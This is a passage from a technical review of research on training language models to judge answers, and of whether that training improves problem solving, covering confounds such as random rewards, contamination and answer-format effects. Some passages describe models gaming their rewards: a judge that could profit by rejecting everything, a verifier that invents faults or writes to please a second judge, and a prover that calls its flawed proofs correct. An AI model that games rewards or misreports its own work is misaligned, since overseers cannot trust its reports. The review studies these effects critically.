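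Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *URPO*, combined judging and solving from the start. They wanted to replace the usual arrangement, in which a separate reward model with fixed weights grades the model in training, with a single model that does both jobs. Each training batch contains three kinds of task:

- **Verifiable problems**, from a set of about 105,000 in mathematics and 14,000 in coding. A rule checks the answer.
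- **Ranking tasks**, from five public collections of preference data. The model reads a question with two or more answers and gives each a score.
- **Open-ended instructions**, from a set of 180,000. The model writes eight responses, reads all eight in one prompt and scores them, and GRPO uses those scores as rewards.

The reward for a ranking task is Kendall's tau, which measures how well two rankings agree. If the model gives answer i the score sᵢ, and gᵢ is higher for answers that people or AI raters preferred, then for N answers

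τ = 2 / (N(N − 1)) × Σ sign[(sᵢ − sⱼ)(gᵢ − gⱼ)]

where the sum covers every pair of answers once. A pair counts +1 if the model put it in the right order, −1 if it put it in the wrong order and 0 if it gave both answers the same score. Suppose the correct order of three answers is A, B, C, and the model scores them 7, 9 and 4. It has A and B the wrong way round but is right about the other two pairs, so the sum is 1 and τ is 2/6 × 1, or about 0.33. Scores of 8, 8 and 4 would earn 0.67, a perfect order earns 1 and a reversed one −1. With only two answers, τ is 1 or −1 unless the model gives a tie, which makes it an ordinary pairwise reward.

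Learning to rank could improve the model's problem solving in two ways here. The model might learn something that helps it solve problems, which would be transfer. It might also become a better grader of its own open-ended answers and so give itself better rewards, which wouldn't be transfer. Lu and colleagues left out the open-ended instructions for the first 100 steps so that the model could learn to grade before its grades were used as rewards.

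The strongest baseline used a separate model, trained to score answers in the same format, as a fixed grader for the open-ended instructions. The table gives the average over GSM8K, MATH500 and two years each of AIME and HMMT.

| Starting model | Untrained | Separate grader | URPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24.7 | 32.7 | 35.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B after SFT | 26.6 | 31.6 | 31.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 18.8 | 39.8 | 39.6 |
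| Llama-3.1-8B, with extra reasoning data | 18.9 | 26.4 | 27.4 |

The 36% relative improvement on AIME in the abstract refers to the first row, where the score rose from 12.1 to 16.5, or between two and three problems out of 60. The preprint, *URPO* (2025), reports the two years separately and shows a gain on both. The AIME 2025 score rose from 10.8 to 15.8, and memorised answers can't explain that rise because the contest was held after Alibaba released Qwen2.5. But the other three starting models gained one point at most, and Qwen3-8B lost slightly.

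Even the three-point gain doesn't isolate the ranking data, because URPO also changed who graded the open-ended answers. Lu and colleagues varied the mixture, which helps a little:

| Ranking : verifiable : open-ended | AlpacaEval (chat) | GSM8K | MATH500 | AIME | Mathematics average | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained Qwen2.5-7B | 41.6 | 82.7 | 59.4 | 2.1 | 24.7 | 57.2 |
| 0 : 1 : 1 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | 62.4 |
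| 1 : 0 : 1 | 43.1 | 72.6 | 66.8 | 12.5 | 28.6 | 84.7 |
| 1 : 1 : 0 | 31.4 | 92.9 | 79.0 | 14.4 | 35.0 | 85.2 |
| 1 : 1 : 1 | 44.8 | 92.0 | 77.4 | 16.5 | 35.7 | not reported |
| 2 : 1 : 1 | 42.9 | 92.0 | 77.6 | 15.8 | 34.9 | not reported |
| 3 : 1 : 1 | 42.1 | 92.7 | 78.2 | 17.5 | 35.8 | not reported |

Comparing the 1 : 1 : 1 model with the 0 : 1 : 1 model, which had no ranking data, would show what ranking adds to solving. Lu and colleagues trained both, but they report only the judging score for the 0 : 1 : 1 model.

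The 1 : 1 : 0 mixture is the next best evidence because it contains no open-ended instructions, so the model never grades itself. It averaged 35.0 in mathematics, 2.4 points above the baseline that used a separate grader and was trained on open-ended instructions instead of rankings. Ranking therefore seems to have been more useful for mathematics than grader-scored chat, although it may only have done less harm. Doubling or tripling the share of ranking data made no consistent difference, which is hard to reconcile with a strong effect of ranking on solving.

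The model trained on the 1 : 0 : 1 mixture saw no verifiable problems, yet its AIME score rose from 2.1 to 12.5, slightly above the 12.1 of the baseline that did train on mathematics. Its GSM8K score fell by ten points. The AIME gain may not be transfer from judging, because the starting model hadn't yet learned to be an assistant, and many kinds of training help such a model finish its reasoning and state an answer. The run also included self-graded answers, so the model wasn't trained on verdicts alone.

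Training on verifiable problems has only a weak effect on judging. Lu and colleagues conclude that it makes the model a better judge, because the 1 : 1 : 0 model scored 85.2 on RewardBench and the separate grader, trained only on preferences, scored 83.6. But the model trained with no verifiable problems scored 84.7, and it slightly beat the 1 : 1 : 0 model on the reasoning part of RewardBench, 85.3 to 84.9. The abstract also combines the best results of two models. The RewardBench score is from the 1 : 1 : 0 model, which scored only 31.4 on AlpacaEval, and the AlpacaEval score of 44.8 is from the 1 : 1 : 1 model.

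### Critique-Coder: one fifth of the data for judging programs

Ruan and colleagues, from the University of Waterloo and the Vector Institute, kept the total number of training examples fixed and converted some of them from solving to judging. This gives the model less practice at solving, so extra practice can't explain any improvement in solving, which makes the comparison cleaner than URPO's.

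The researchers trained Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, both set to reason before answering, on about 23,000 programming problems with test cases. For a solving example, the reward is the fraction of tests that the model's program passes. For a judging example, the model decides whether a given program solves a problem correctly, and the reward is 1 if its verdict matches the label. The programs to be judged came from Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B-Instruct, a larger model that solves fewer of these problems (32%) than Qwen3-4B does with reasoning (44%). The researchers chose it so that the 4B model wouldn't be learning from a stronger teacher.

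The labels are imperfect, because a program counted as correct if it passed more than 80% of its tests. Ruan and colleagues don't describe balancing correct and incorrect programs. Since most programs were wrong, a judge could probably have earned more than half the reward by rejecting everything. They multiplied the judging reward by 0.8 in the first phase to stop it from dominating, but GRPO's normalisation cancels a constant factor, so this probably had no effect.

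| Starting model | Share of judging data | EvalPlus | BigCodeBench | BigCodeBench-Hard | Aider Polyglot | LiveCodeBench v5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | untrained | 85.2 | 42.0 | 20.9 | 21.8 | 54.2 | 44.8 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0% | 84.9 | 40.6 | 23.0 | 23.6 | 56.6 | 45.7 |
| Qwen3-4B | 20% | 86.5 | 43.1 | 23.0 | 24.4 | 59.0 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-4B | 50% | 86.5 | 42.4 | 22.3 | 24.0 | 56.0 | 46.2 |
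| Qwen3-4B | 100% | 85.2 | 41.6 | 17.6 | 21.3 | 56.6 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B | untrained | 85.8 | 44.6 | 23.6 | 28.4 | 57.5 | 48.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0% | 86.2 | 44.5 | 24.3 | 34.5 | 59.6 | 49.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | 20% | 87.7 | 46.6 | 27.0 | 35.6 | 60.8 | 51.5 |

Models trained with 20% judging data matched or beat solving-only models on every test at both sizes. The LiveCodeBench scores are weaker evidence because the researchers used that test to choose which checkpoint to keep. On the other four scores, the average advantage over solving-only training is 1.2 points at 4B and 1.9 at 8B. The advantage is small, but its consistency makes chance a less likely explanation.

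The model trained only on judging is closer to what an overseer's developer would build, and it got no better at coding overall. Its LiveCodeBench score rose by 2.4 points, as much as with solving-only training. Its BigCodeBench-Hard score fell by 3.3 points, or about five tasks, and its average across the benchmarks other than LiveCodeBench fell by about one point. Ruan and colleagues suggest that too much judging data makes a model inclined to assess programs instead of writing them. If so, the drop may reflect that habit more than a loss of skill, and a little solving training might undo it, as JudgeRLVR's solving stage did in mathematics.

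Ruan and colleagues also tested the 4B models on four logic tasks from BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning problems. The average score was 46.7 before training, 48.8 after solving-only training and 52.8 after training with 20% judging data. The 4-point gap between the two trained models, or roughly 28 more correct answers out of 720, is larger than any gap in the coding averages. The model trained with judging data scored higher on all four tasks. As with JudgeRLVR, judging seems to have helped more outside the training domain than inside it, but the researchers didn't test the judging-only model on these tasks.

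The two studies disagree about how judging helps. Critique-Coder reasoned for longer than the solving-only model, and Ruan and colleagues take that as a sign of more thorough reflection. Duo and colleagues found shorter reasoning and attribute their gains to less wasted effort. Both explanations could be true of different models, but reasoning length can't be evidence that judging helps if longer and shorter reasoning are both treated as support.

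Critique-Coder also did not become a useful judge of its own work. The researchers had the 4B model write ten programs for each LiveCodeBench problem, judged each program 64 times and kept the one with the most favourable verdicts. This did no better than taking a single program. They argue that the judging data improved the reasoning that comes before an answer, not the ability to check a finished one. They do not report judging accuracy before and after training, so the model's solving may have improved while its judging hardly did, which is the opposite of what an overseer needs.

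*V1* suggests a reason for that failure. Models that score their own solutions one at a time tend to overrate plausible wrong ones, and they choose better when they compare two. *V1* therefore jointly trained a model to solve problems and judge pairs of solutions, which raised first-attempt accuracy by up to 8.7% over solving-only training.

*Teaching Agents to Code Reliably* (2026) applies a related idea to an agent that repairs real software. Every version starts from the same fine-tuned model, which resolved 35.2% of 270 held-out issues. Rewarding only correct repairs raised this to 39.6%, and adding a reward for verification raised it to 40.7%. Also assigning credit to individual tokens raised it to 43.0%, but shuffling that credit lowered it to 40.0%, so most of the last gain depended on crediting the right tokens. The verification reward appears to apply to checks the agent writes for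 its own repairs. Writing a good check is closer to solving than judging someone else's program is, so these results are weaker evidence about reasoning judges than Critique-Coder's.

### DeepSeekMath-V2: a judge that becomes a prover

In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) used the same order as JudgeRLVR in a much larger system for writing mathematical proofs. They first trained a verifier, a judge that reads a proof, lists its faults and scores it 1 for complete, 0.5 for minor errors or 0 for fatally flawed. Mathematicians scored the first set of proofs. The verifier's reward was 1 minus the difference between its score and theirs, if its output followed the required format.

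As with J1's triangle problem, a verifier can earn the reward with a bad explanation, because it may invent faults and still give the right score. Shao and colleagues trained a second judge to check whether the faults were real and justified the score, and multiplied the verifier's reward by the result. The average quality of the verifier's analyses rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. The second judge also measured this quality, so the verifier may partly have learned to write analyses that this judge rates highly. Still, explanations can evidently change a good deal without changing verdict accuracy, which is all that most judging benchmarks measure.

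Shao and colleagues then turned the verifier into a prover by continuing to train the same weights. The prover writes a proof and then an analysis of it, and the reward is 0.76 times the proof's score plus 0.24 times the analysis's score. A proof that scores 0 still gets a reward of 0.24 if the analysis describes its faults accurately, but gets nothing if the analysis calls it perfect. A perfect proof gets 0.76, or 1 if the analysis is also right. They added the analysis term because a prover trained without it tended to call its proofs correct even when the verifier easily found flaws, which is another sign that learning to solve doesn't by itself teach a model to judge its own work. They repeated the cycle several times, always training on verification first.

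The final model solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, an undergraduate competition, using a very large amount of computation per problem. One model can therefore be both a strong prover and a capable judge of proofs. The results don't establish whether the judging stage made it a better prover, because Shao and colleagues report no prover that skipped the stage and no test of the verifier's proofs from before it was trained as a prover. Removing the 0.24 term would instead test the effect of rewarding judging during the solving stage.

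Developers can run the first of those comparisons, as Duo and colleagues did with Xiaomi and as ByteDance did for programming. Neither team used written proofs, which have no final answer for a rule to check and for which a prover depends on its judge for every reward.

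## Controls and ablations: what else could explain the gains

In several of the experiments above, models solved more problems after training on verdicts alone, usually by one to four points on average. Transfer from judging to solving would explain this, but so would other effects of reinforcement learning. It may bring out ability that the model already had, regardless of the reward. It may help the model recall test problems from its pretraining data. It may only preserve skills that a comparison model lost. Or it may change how the model writes its answers, so that a grading program marks more of them correct.

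### Why rewarding verdicts could improve solving

Judges fail mostly on hard problems. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of unreliable rewards, describes one verifier that had no reference answers. It rejected 49.0% of the correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems, but only 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. A judge therefore has the most reward to gain on hard problems, and the surest way to gain it is to solve them. GRPO then reinforces the solution along with the verdict. A habit of checking could also carry over, which would explain why verdict-trained models recovered better from planted errors.

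How strongly this works depends on how closely the verdict follows the solution. Gupta and Joshi give a formula for training with an unreliable answer checker. If the checker rewards a share ρ⁺ of wrong answers and rejects a share ρ⁻ of right ones, the learning signal shrinks by the factor

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

A reward for verdicts acts as an unreliable check on the solution inside the judgment. Suppose a judge gives the right verdict 95% of the time when its own solution is right and 55% of the time when its solution is wrong. Then ρ⁻ is 0.05, ρ⁺ is 0.55, and J, the difference between the two rates of right verdicts, is 0.40. The reward therefore favors correct solutions 40% as strongly as a direct reward would. If the verdict is right equally often in both cases, J is zero and the reward provides no training signal for solving.

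Some models have a J close to zero before training. Sun and colleagues' figures for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct imply a J of about 0.09 on MMLU-Pro and roughly zero on MATH. The figures come from comparing verdicts with separate attempts at the same problems, so they are only a rough guide. J should rise as a judge learns to use its own solutions.

A low J doesn't rule out a large gain. In one surveyed study, researchers flipped the rewards for 40% of the questions, which gives a J of 0.2. Qwen2.5-7B still rose from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH500, compared with 75.9% with clean rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, and Qwen models can improve on MATH500 even when the reward contains no information.

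### Gains that appear whatever the reward

*Spurious Rewards* (Shao, Li and colleagues, 2025; not the Shao and colleagues who built DeepSeekMath-V2) used GRPO with several different rewards to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen2.5 specialised in mathematics. The model scored 49.4% on MATH500 before training.

| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH500 |
|---|---|
| the correct answer | 29.1 |
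| the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| a coin toss | 21.4 |
| any answer in a box | 13.8 |

When rewards are assigned by coin toss, GRPO's advantages average out to zero, so the reward shouldn't push the model in any direction. Shao and colleagues trace the gains from random rewards to clipping, which limits how much credit an update gives for changing a token's probability. The usual limits are 20% above and below the old value. Once a token's probability falls below the lower limit, only upward pushes count, and once it rises above the upper limit, only downward pushes do. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a token with a probability of 0.85. Its upper limit would be 1.02, which no probability can reach, so only the lower limit takes effect and the net push is upward. A token at 0.5 can cross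 either limit, and the pushes roughly cancel. Random rewards therefore make likely tokens more likely. When Shao and colleagues removed the clipping, training with random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain.

Training made this model more likely to use a helpful strategy, writing Python code in its solutions. Before training, it wrote code in 65% of its solutions, although it had no way to run it. It got 61% of those solutions right, compared with 28% of the solutions without code. After training with any of the weak or random rewards, it wrote code in about 90% or more of its solutions. Making it begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Llama and OLMo models either did not tend to write code or used it badly, and random rewards mostly left their scores flat or lowered them.

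The 49.4% starting score is disputed. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu (2025), in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims*, argue that a trained model should at least beat what better prompting achieves without training. Graphcore Research's commentary, *Spurious Rewards*, gives a corrected baseline of 64.3%. Measured from that baseline, coin-toss rewards add only 6.5 points and rewards for correct answers add 14.2. In their February 2026 revision, Shao and colleagues warn that large gains on Qwen models may not reflect improved capability.

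The effect of random rewards also depends on the prompt. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), training on strings of random tokens had sharply different results with and without a mathematics instruction. A judging prompt contains a whole mathematics problem and often an instruction to solve it, so training on such prompts might bring out problem-solving habits even when the verdict labels are meaningless.

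In *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026) ran a random-reward control on a newer model. They trained Qwen3-1.7B for 100 steps on 5,584 MATH problems, varying only the reward. Its MATH500 score was 72.2 before training, 72.8 after training with random rewards and 76.9 after training with the answer key. Random rewards still changed which problems the model solved. It gained 25 that the starting model had failed in all four attempts, but lost 22 others. With the answer key, it gained 32 and lost 12.

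This experiment trains a solver, not a judge, so it doesn't show what rewarding a judge's verdicts at random would do. It also has only one run per reward, and the listed settings don't include the number of updates per batch. With a single update per batch, clipping never takes effect, so a random reward would not push the model in any consistent direction.

Models that have already had assistant training seem less prone to this effect. Wu and colleagues found only marginal gains when they used the same rewards on Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. The self-verification study also started from Instruct models, but URPO's largest gain came from a raw base model, so the effect is more of a concern there.

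Training a control judge on coin-toss rewards would distinguish this explanation from transfer, but only if the control run used the same clipping and number of updates per batch as the real run.

Rewarding wrong verdicts would be a poor substitute for rewarding verdicts at random. Unlike a solver, which can give a wrong answer without knowing the right one, a judge choosing between two answers can be reliably wrong only if it can tell which is better. This is probably why VeriThinker worked about as well with its two labels swapped.

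### Test problems in the pretraining data

Qwen2.5 models appear to have seen many MATH500 problems before. Wu and colleagues gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often the models completed the rest word for word.

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 54.6% | 21.2% | 3.8% |
| AMC | 42.2% | 33.7% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 13.3% | 0% |
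| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Minerva | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Qwen2.5-Math-7B answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH500 problems correctly, although the missing text often contained the question. On LiveMathBench, whose problems appeared after the model's release, it scored 2.0%.

Memorised problems can inflate a gain even though the starting model has memorised them too. If a model has memorised a solution but often departs from it partway through, any training that makes its most likely words more likely will help it finish, raising its score without improving its mathematics.

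To test this, Wu and colleagues generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, each with a fixed number of calculation steps. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 700 problems of five steps and, separately, 700 of ten steps. Because the answers are long decimals that a model rarely gets exactly right, the reward for an answer a when the correct answer is b was

r = 1 − 0.5 × min(|a − b|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|a − b| / |b|, 1)

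A tiny constant in the last denominator prevents division by zero. If the correct answer is 10, an answer of 10.5 earns 1 − 0.25 − 0.025, or 0.725. Performance rose steadily with this reward. It was unstable and showed no reliable gain with random rewards, and it collapsed with inverted rewards.

Wu and colleagues conclude that contamination, not mathematical strength, explains the gains from random rewards on MATH500. The leaked problems are good evidence of contamination, but the arithmetic experiment doesn't isolate its effect, because long decimal calculations differ from competition problems in many other ways. For example, a habit such as writing Python may be less useful in the calculations. Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B kept its accuracy when they changed the numbers in familiar problems, so it had learned methods as well as answers. *Exploration vs Exploitation*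 (2025) argues that random-reward updates mainly change how varied a model's outputs are. It also reports no overlap between its training problems and the sources listed for Qwen2.5-Math, but that doesn't show whether the test problems had leaked.

Contamination could explain part of the self-verification result. Compared with untrained scores from other papers, verdict training raised the 7B model's accuracy by 10.0 points on AIME 2024, which had partly leaked, and by 4.0 on AIME 2025, which apparently hadn't. Solving training raised it by 6.9 and 10.4. We would expect this pattern if verdict training mostly helped the model recall old problems while solving training helped it with new ones. But verdict training raised the 3B model's accuracy by about the same amount on both tests, and the tests are small.

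In JudgeRLVR's judging stage, the judge gained 1.3 points on AIME 2024, 2.2 on AIME 2025 and 4.4 on HMMT 2025, which doesn't fit this pattern. But its starting model was built on Qwen3, which Alibaba released after all three contests, so even the newer problems could have been in the model's training data.

Testing the judge and its starting model on problems written after the starting model's release would show whether the judge's gain comes from recall or transfer. If the new problems are of similar difficulty, a gain from transfer should stay about the same size, while a gain from recall should disappear.

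### Skills that the judge kept and the comparison model lost

A judge can outscore a comparison model without having learned anything about solving problems, if the other model's training damaged its skills. This happens easily when the comparison model was trained with SFT. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) compared SFT with reinforcement learning at similar levels of performance on a new task, and found that reinforcement learning preserved earlier abilities much better. The amount of forgetting depended on the KL divergence between the trained and starting models on the new task. KL divergence measures how differently two models distribute probability over their outputs.

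This is probably because reinforcement learning samples the model's own outputs and makes some of them more probable, so it tends to find a way of doing the task that is close to what the model already does. SFT trains the model to imitate text from elsewhere, which may be very unlike its own. A judge trained with reinforcement learning should therefore keep most of its ability to solve problems, as the RM-R1 models did.

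Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, show that a comparison with SFT can be very misleading. They trained each of two starting models separately with reinforcement learning and SFT, using the same data. The table averages their results over five tests of science, medical and commonsense knowledge.

| Starting model | Before training | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
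|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.7 | 40.8 | 55.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 38.0 | 32.6 | 47.8 |

Qwen2.5-7B scored 14.8 points higher with reinforcement learning than with SFT, but 12.9 of those points come from SFT lowering the model's score. Qwen3-4B-Base improved by almost ten points with reinforcement learning, but most of that gain came from one test, CommonsenseQA, where its score rose from 20.1 to 50.5. Random guessing among that test's five options would score 20, so the model may have learned more about selecting an option properly than about commonsense.

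Shi and colleagues also looked for the cause inside the models by training a sparse crosscoder, a network that describes the internal activity of several models with one shared set of features. SFT quickly added many specialised features, while reinforcement learning changed less and kept most of the starting model's. Using questions that only the model trained with reinforcement learning got right, they then looked for features that were more active in that model than in the starting model across all the tasks. Switching these features off made the trained model generalise worse, and strengthening them in the starting model improved its scores.

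That last result suggests that the starting model already had part of the ability, which fits the idea that reinforcement learning brings out existing skills. The models in this study were solvers, but the same method could show whether the features a judge uses to reach verdicts also help it solve new problems, which would be direct evidence of transfer.

Retaining abilities that the comparison models lost explains only part of the judges' lead. Outside mathematics, JudgeRLVR's judge scored 4.1 points higher than the model trained on solving, but only 0.8 of those points came from the solving model getting worse. LLaVA-Critic-R1 beat its SFT version by 3.6 points, of which 0.6 came from the SFT version getting worse. On MATH500, however, much of the lead of the verdict-trained models in the self-verification study probably came from a control that got worse.

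Comparing the judge's score with its starting model's under the same conditions is enough to test whether retention explains the gains, because retention alone can at most preserve the starting model's score.

### Answer format, length and cut-off outputs

Most benchmark scores depend on an extractor, a program that finds the final answer in a model's output. *Same Answer, New Box* (Lyu, 2026) measured how much of a gain can come from this step. Lyu compared four 7B models, trained by reinforcement learning mainly on mathematics, with their starting models on MMLU, MMLU-Pro and ARC-Challenge, a science test. Extractors from public evaluation code reported an average gain of 22.5 points. On the same outputs, an extractor that accepts an answer either in a box or in the surrounding text reported a gain of only 4.0 points. The other 18.5 points, 82% of the original gain, came from the trained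 models putting their answers in a box, where the public extractors looked first.

The choice of answer extractor can change the sign of the result. On the same outputs from one model on ARC-Challenge, the score rose 30.6 points with two extractors, rose 1.0 with a third and fell 1.8 with a fourth. When language models read the full responses instead, an estimated 77% of the gain was due to format, close to Lyu's own figure. But for a 32B model trained with another recipe, the share was only about 2%, because its starting model already boxed its answers when asked.

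Some of the gains from judge training may also come from learning the answer format. JudgeRLVR and LLaVA-Critic-R1 both trained the model to put its verdict in a box, which could carry over to multiple-choice tests such as GPQA. Format is less of a concern on MATH500 and GSM8K, where Lyu found boxes in 96 to 97% of the readable outputs both before and after training. Training LLaVA-Critic-R1 on format alone also reproduced only a small part of its gain.

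Comparisons between papers are more vulnerable to differences in evaluation setup. Gupta and Joshi cite evidence that answer extraction alone can shift MATH scores by up to 10 points, which is more than any of the MATH differences between the self-verification models and the untrained models whose scores come from other papers. Wu and colleagues found that the official chat template sharply lowers the scores of raw Qwen base models, and that much of the apparent gain from training came from reversing this drop.

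Training can also change answer length, so a token limit can affect some models more than others. Besides the answer key and the coin toss, Agnihotri and Kapoor used rewards from two versions of a 27B judge, an ordinary one and one their company had trained to give its verdicts as probabilities. The table shows how each reward affected the 1.7B solver on MATH500.

| Reward | Score | Average tokens | Cut off at 3,072 tokens |
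|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.2 | 837 | 4.3% |
| Coin toss | 72.8 | 863 | 5.0% |
| Ordinary judge | 75.5 | 856 | 4.0% |
| Probability judge | 76.8 | 1,056 | 9.7% |
| Answer key | 76.9 | 1,049 | 9.2% |

The ordinary judge's rewards raised the score by more than three points without making the answers much longer, so a solver can improve without writing much more. A length limit can also hide a gain. If half of the 9.2% of answers cut off in the answer-key run would have ended correctly, the model would have scored 4.6 points higher, about as much as it gained from training. On AIME 2024, the limit cut off 64% of that model's answers, compared with 37% before training.

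The solving-only models in the self-verification study and JudgeRLVR probably lost points this way too. JudgeRLVR's counts of backtracking words can't show how many points were lost, because they measure style, not correctness.

Researchers can test for format effects by rescoring the saved outputs with an extractor that recognises every stated answer. They can test for cut-offs by generating new answers with a length limit high enough that almost all of them finish. A gain from transfer should remain after both changes.

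### How noisy a 30-problem test is

Some gains may be nothing more than luck in which problems a test contains. Suppose a model's success rate differs from problem to problem with a standard deviation of σ, and the model makes k attempts at each of n problems. The standard error of its average score is

√((σ² + w/k) / n)

where w is the average of p(1 − p) over the problems, and p is the success rate on each. More attempts shrink only the second term. For AIME, n is 30. With σ at 0.3 and an average success rate of 50%, w is 0.16. The standard error is then 9.1 points with one attempt per problem and 5.8 with 16. With unlimited attempts it is still 0.3/√30, or about 5.5 points. That is how much the score would typically vary if the contest had used 30 other problems of the same kind.

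When two models are tested on the same problems, some of this variation cancels, because a hard problem is hard for both. The uncertainty then depends on how much the gain varies from problem to problem. Suppose a model gains ten points on AIME because three problems went from never solved to always solved and the other 27 didn't change. The standard deviation of the gains is again 0.3, so the standard error is again 5.5 points, and the true gain could be close to zero. If the solve rate had instead risen by ten points on each of the 30 problems, the gain would be far more certain. Verdict training raised the average score on AIME 2024 by ten points, but the average doesn't show whether the gain came from a few problems or was spread evenly across all of them.

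Agnihotri and Kapoor report such paired comparisons. With rewards from the probability judge, their solver gained 3.3 points on 60 AIME problems (p = 0.09), which implies a standard error of about 1.9 points even with 16 attempts at each problem. JudgeRLVR's judging stage gained even less on each AIME, so none of these gains means much alone. Its improvement on nine of ten tests is stronger evidence, since that would happen only about 1% of the time if each test were equally likely to go up or down. But all ten scores come from the same training run, so they aren't independent.

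Larger tests give more precise estimates. On MATH500, the same solver's gain of 4.65 points had a 95% interval from 3.0 to 6.55, which implies a standard error of about 0.9. With the same variation per problem, getting the standard error down to one point takes about 400 problems, or about thirteen years of AIMEs. Scores can still vary on a test that large. Agnihotri and Kapoor tested one trained model twice on MATH500 and got 74.85 and 73.90, and a second training run could differ by more. Many of the gains from verdict training are only one to three points, so a single run on a single test can't establish them.
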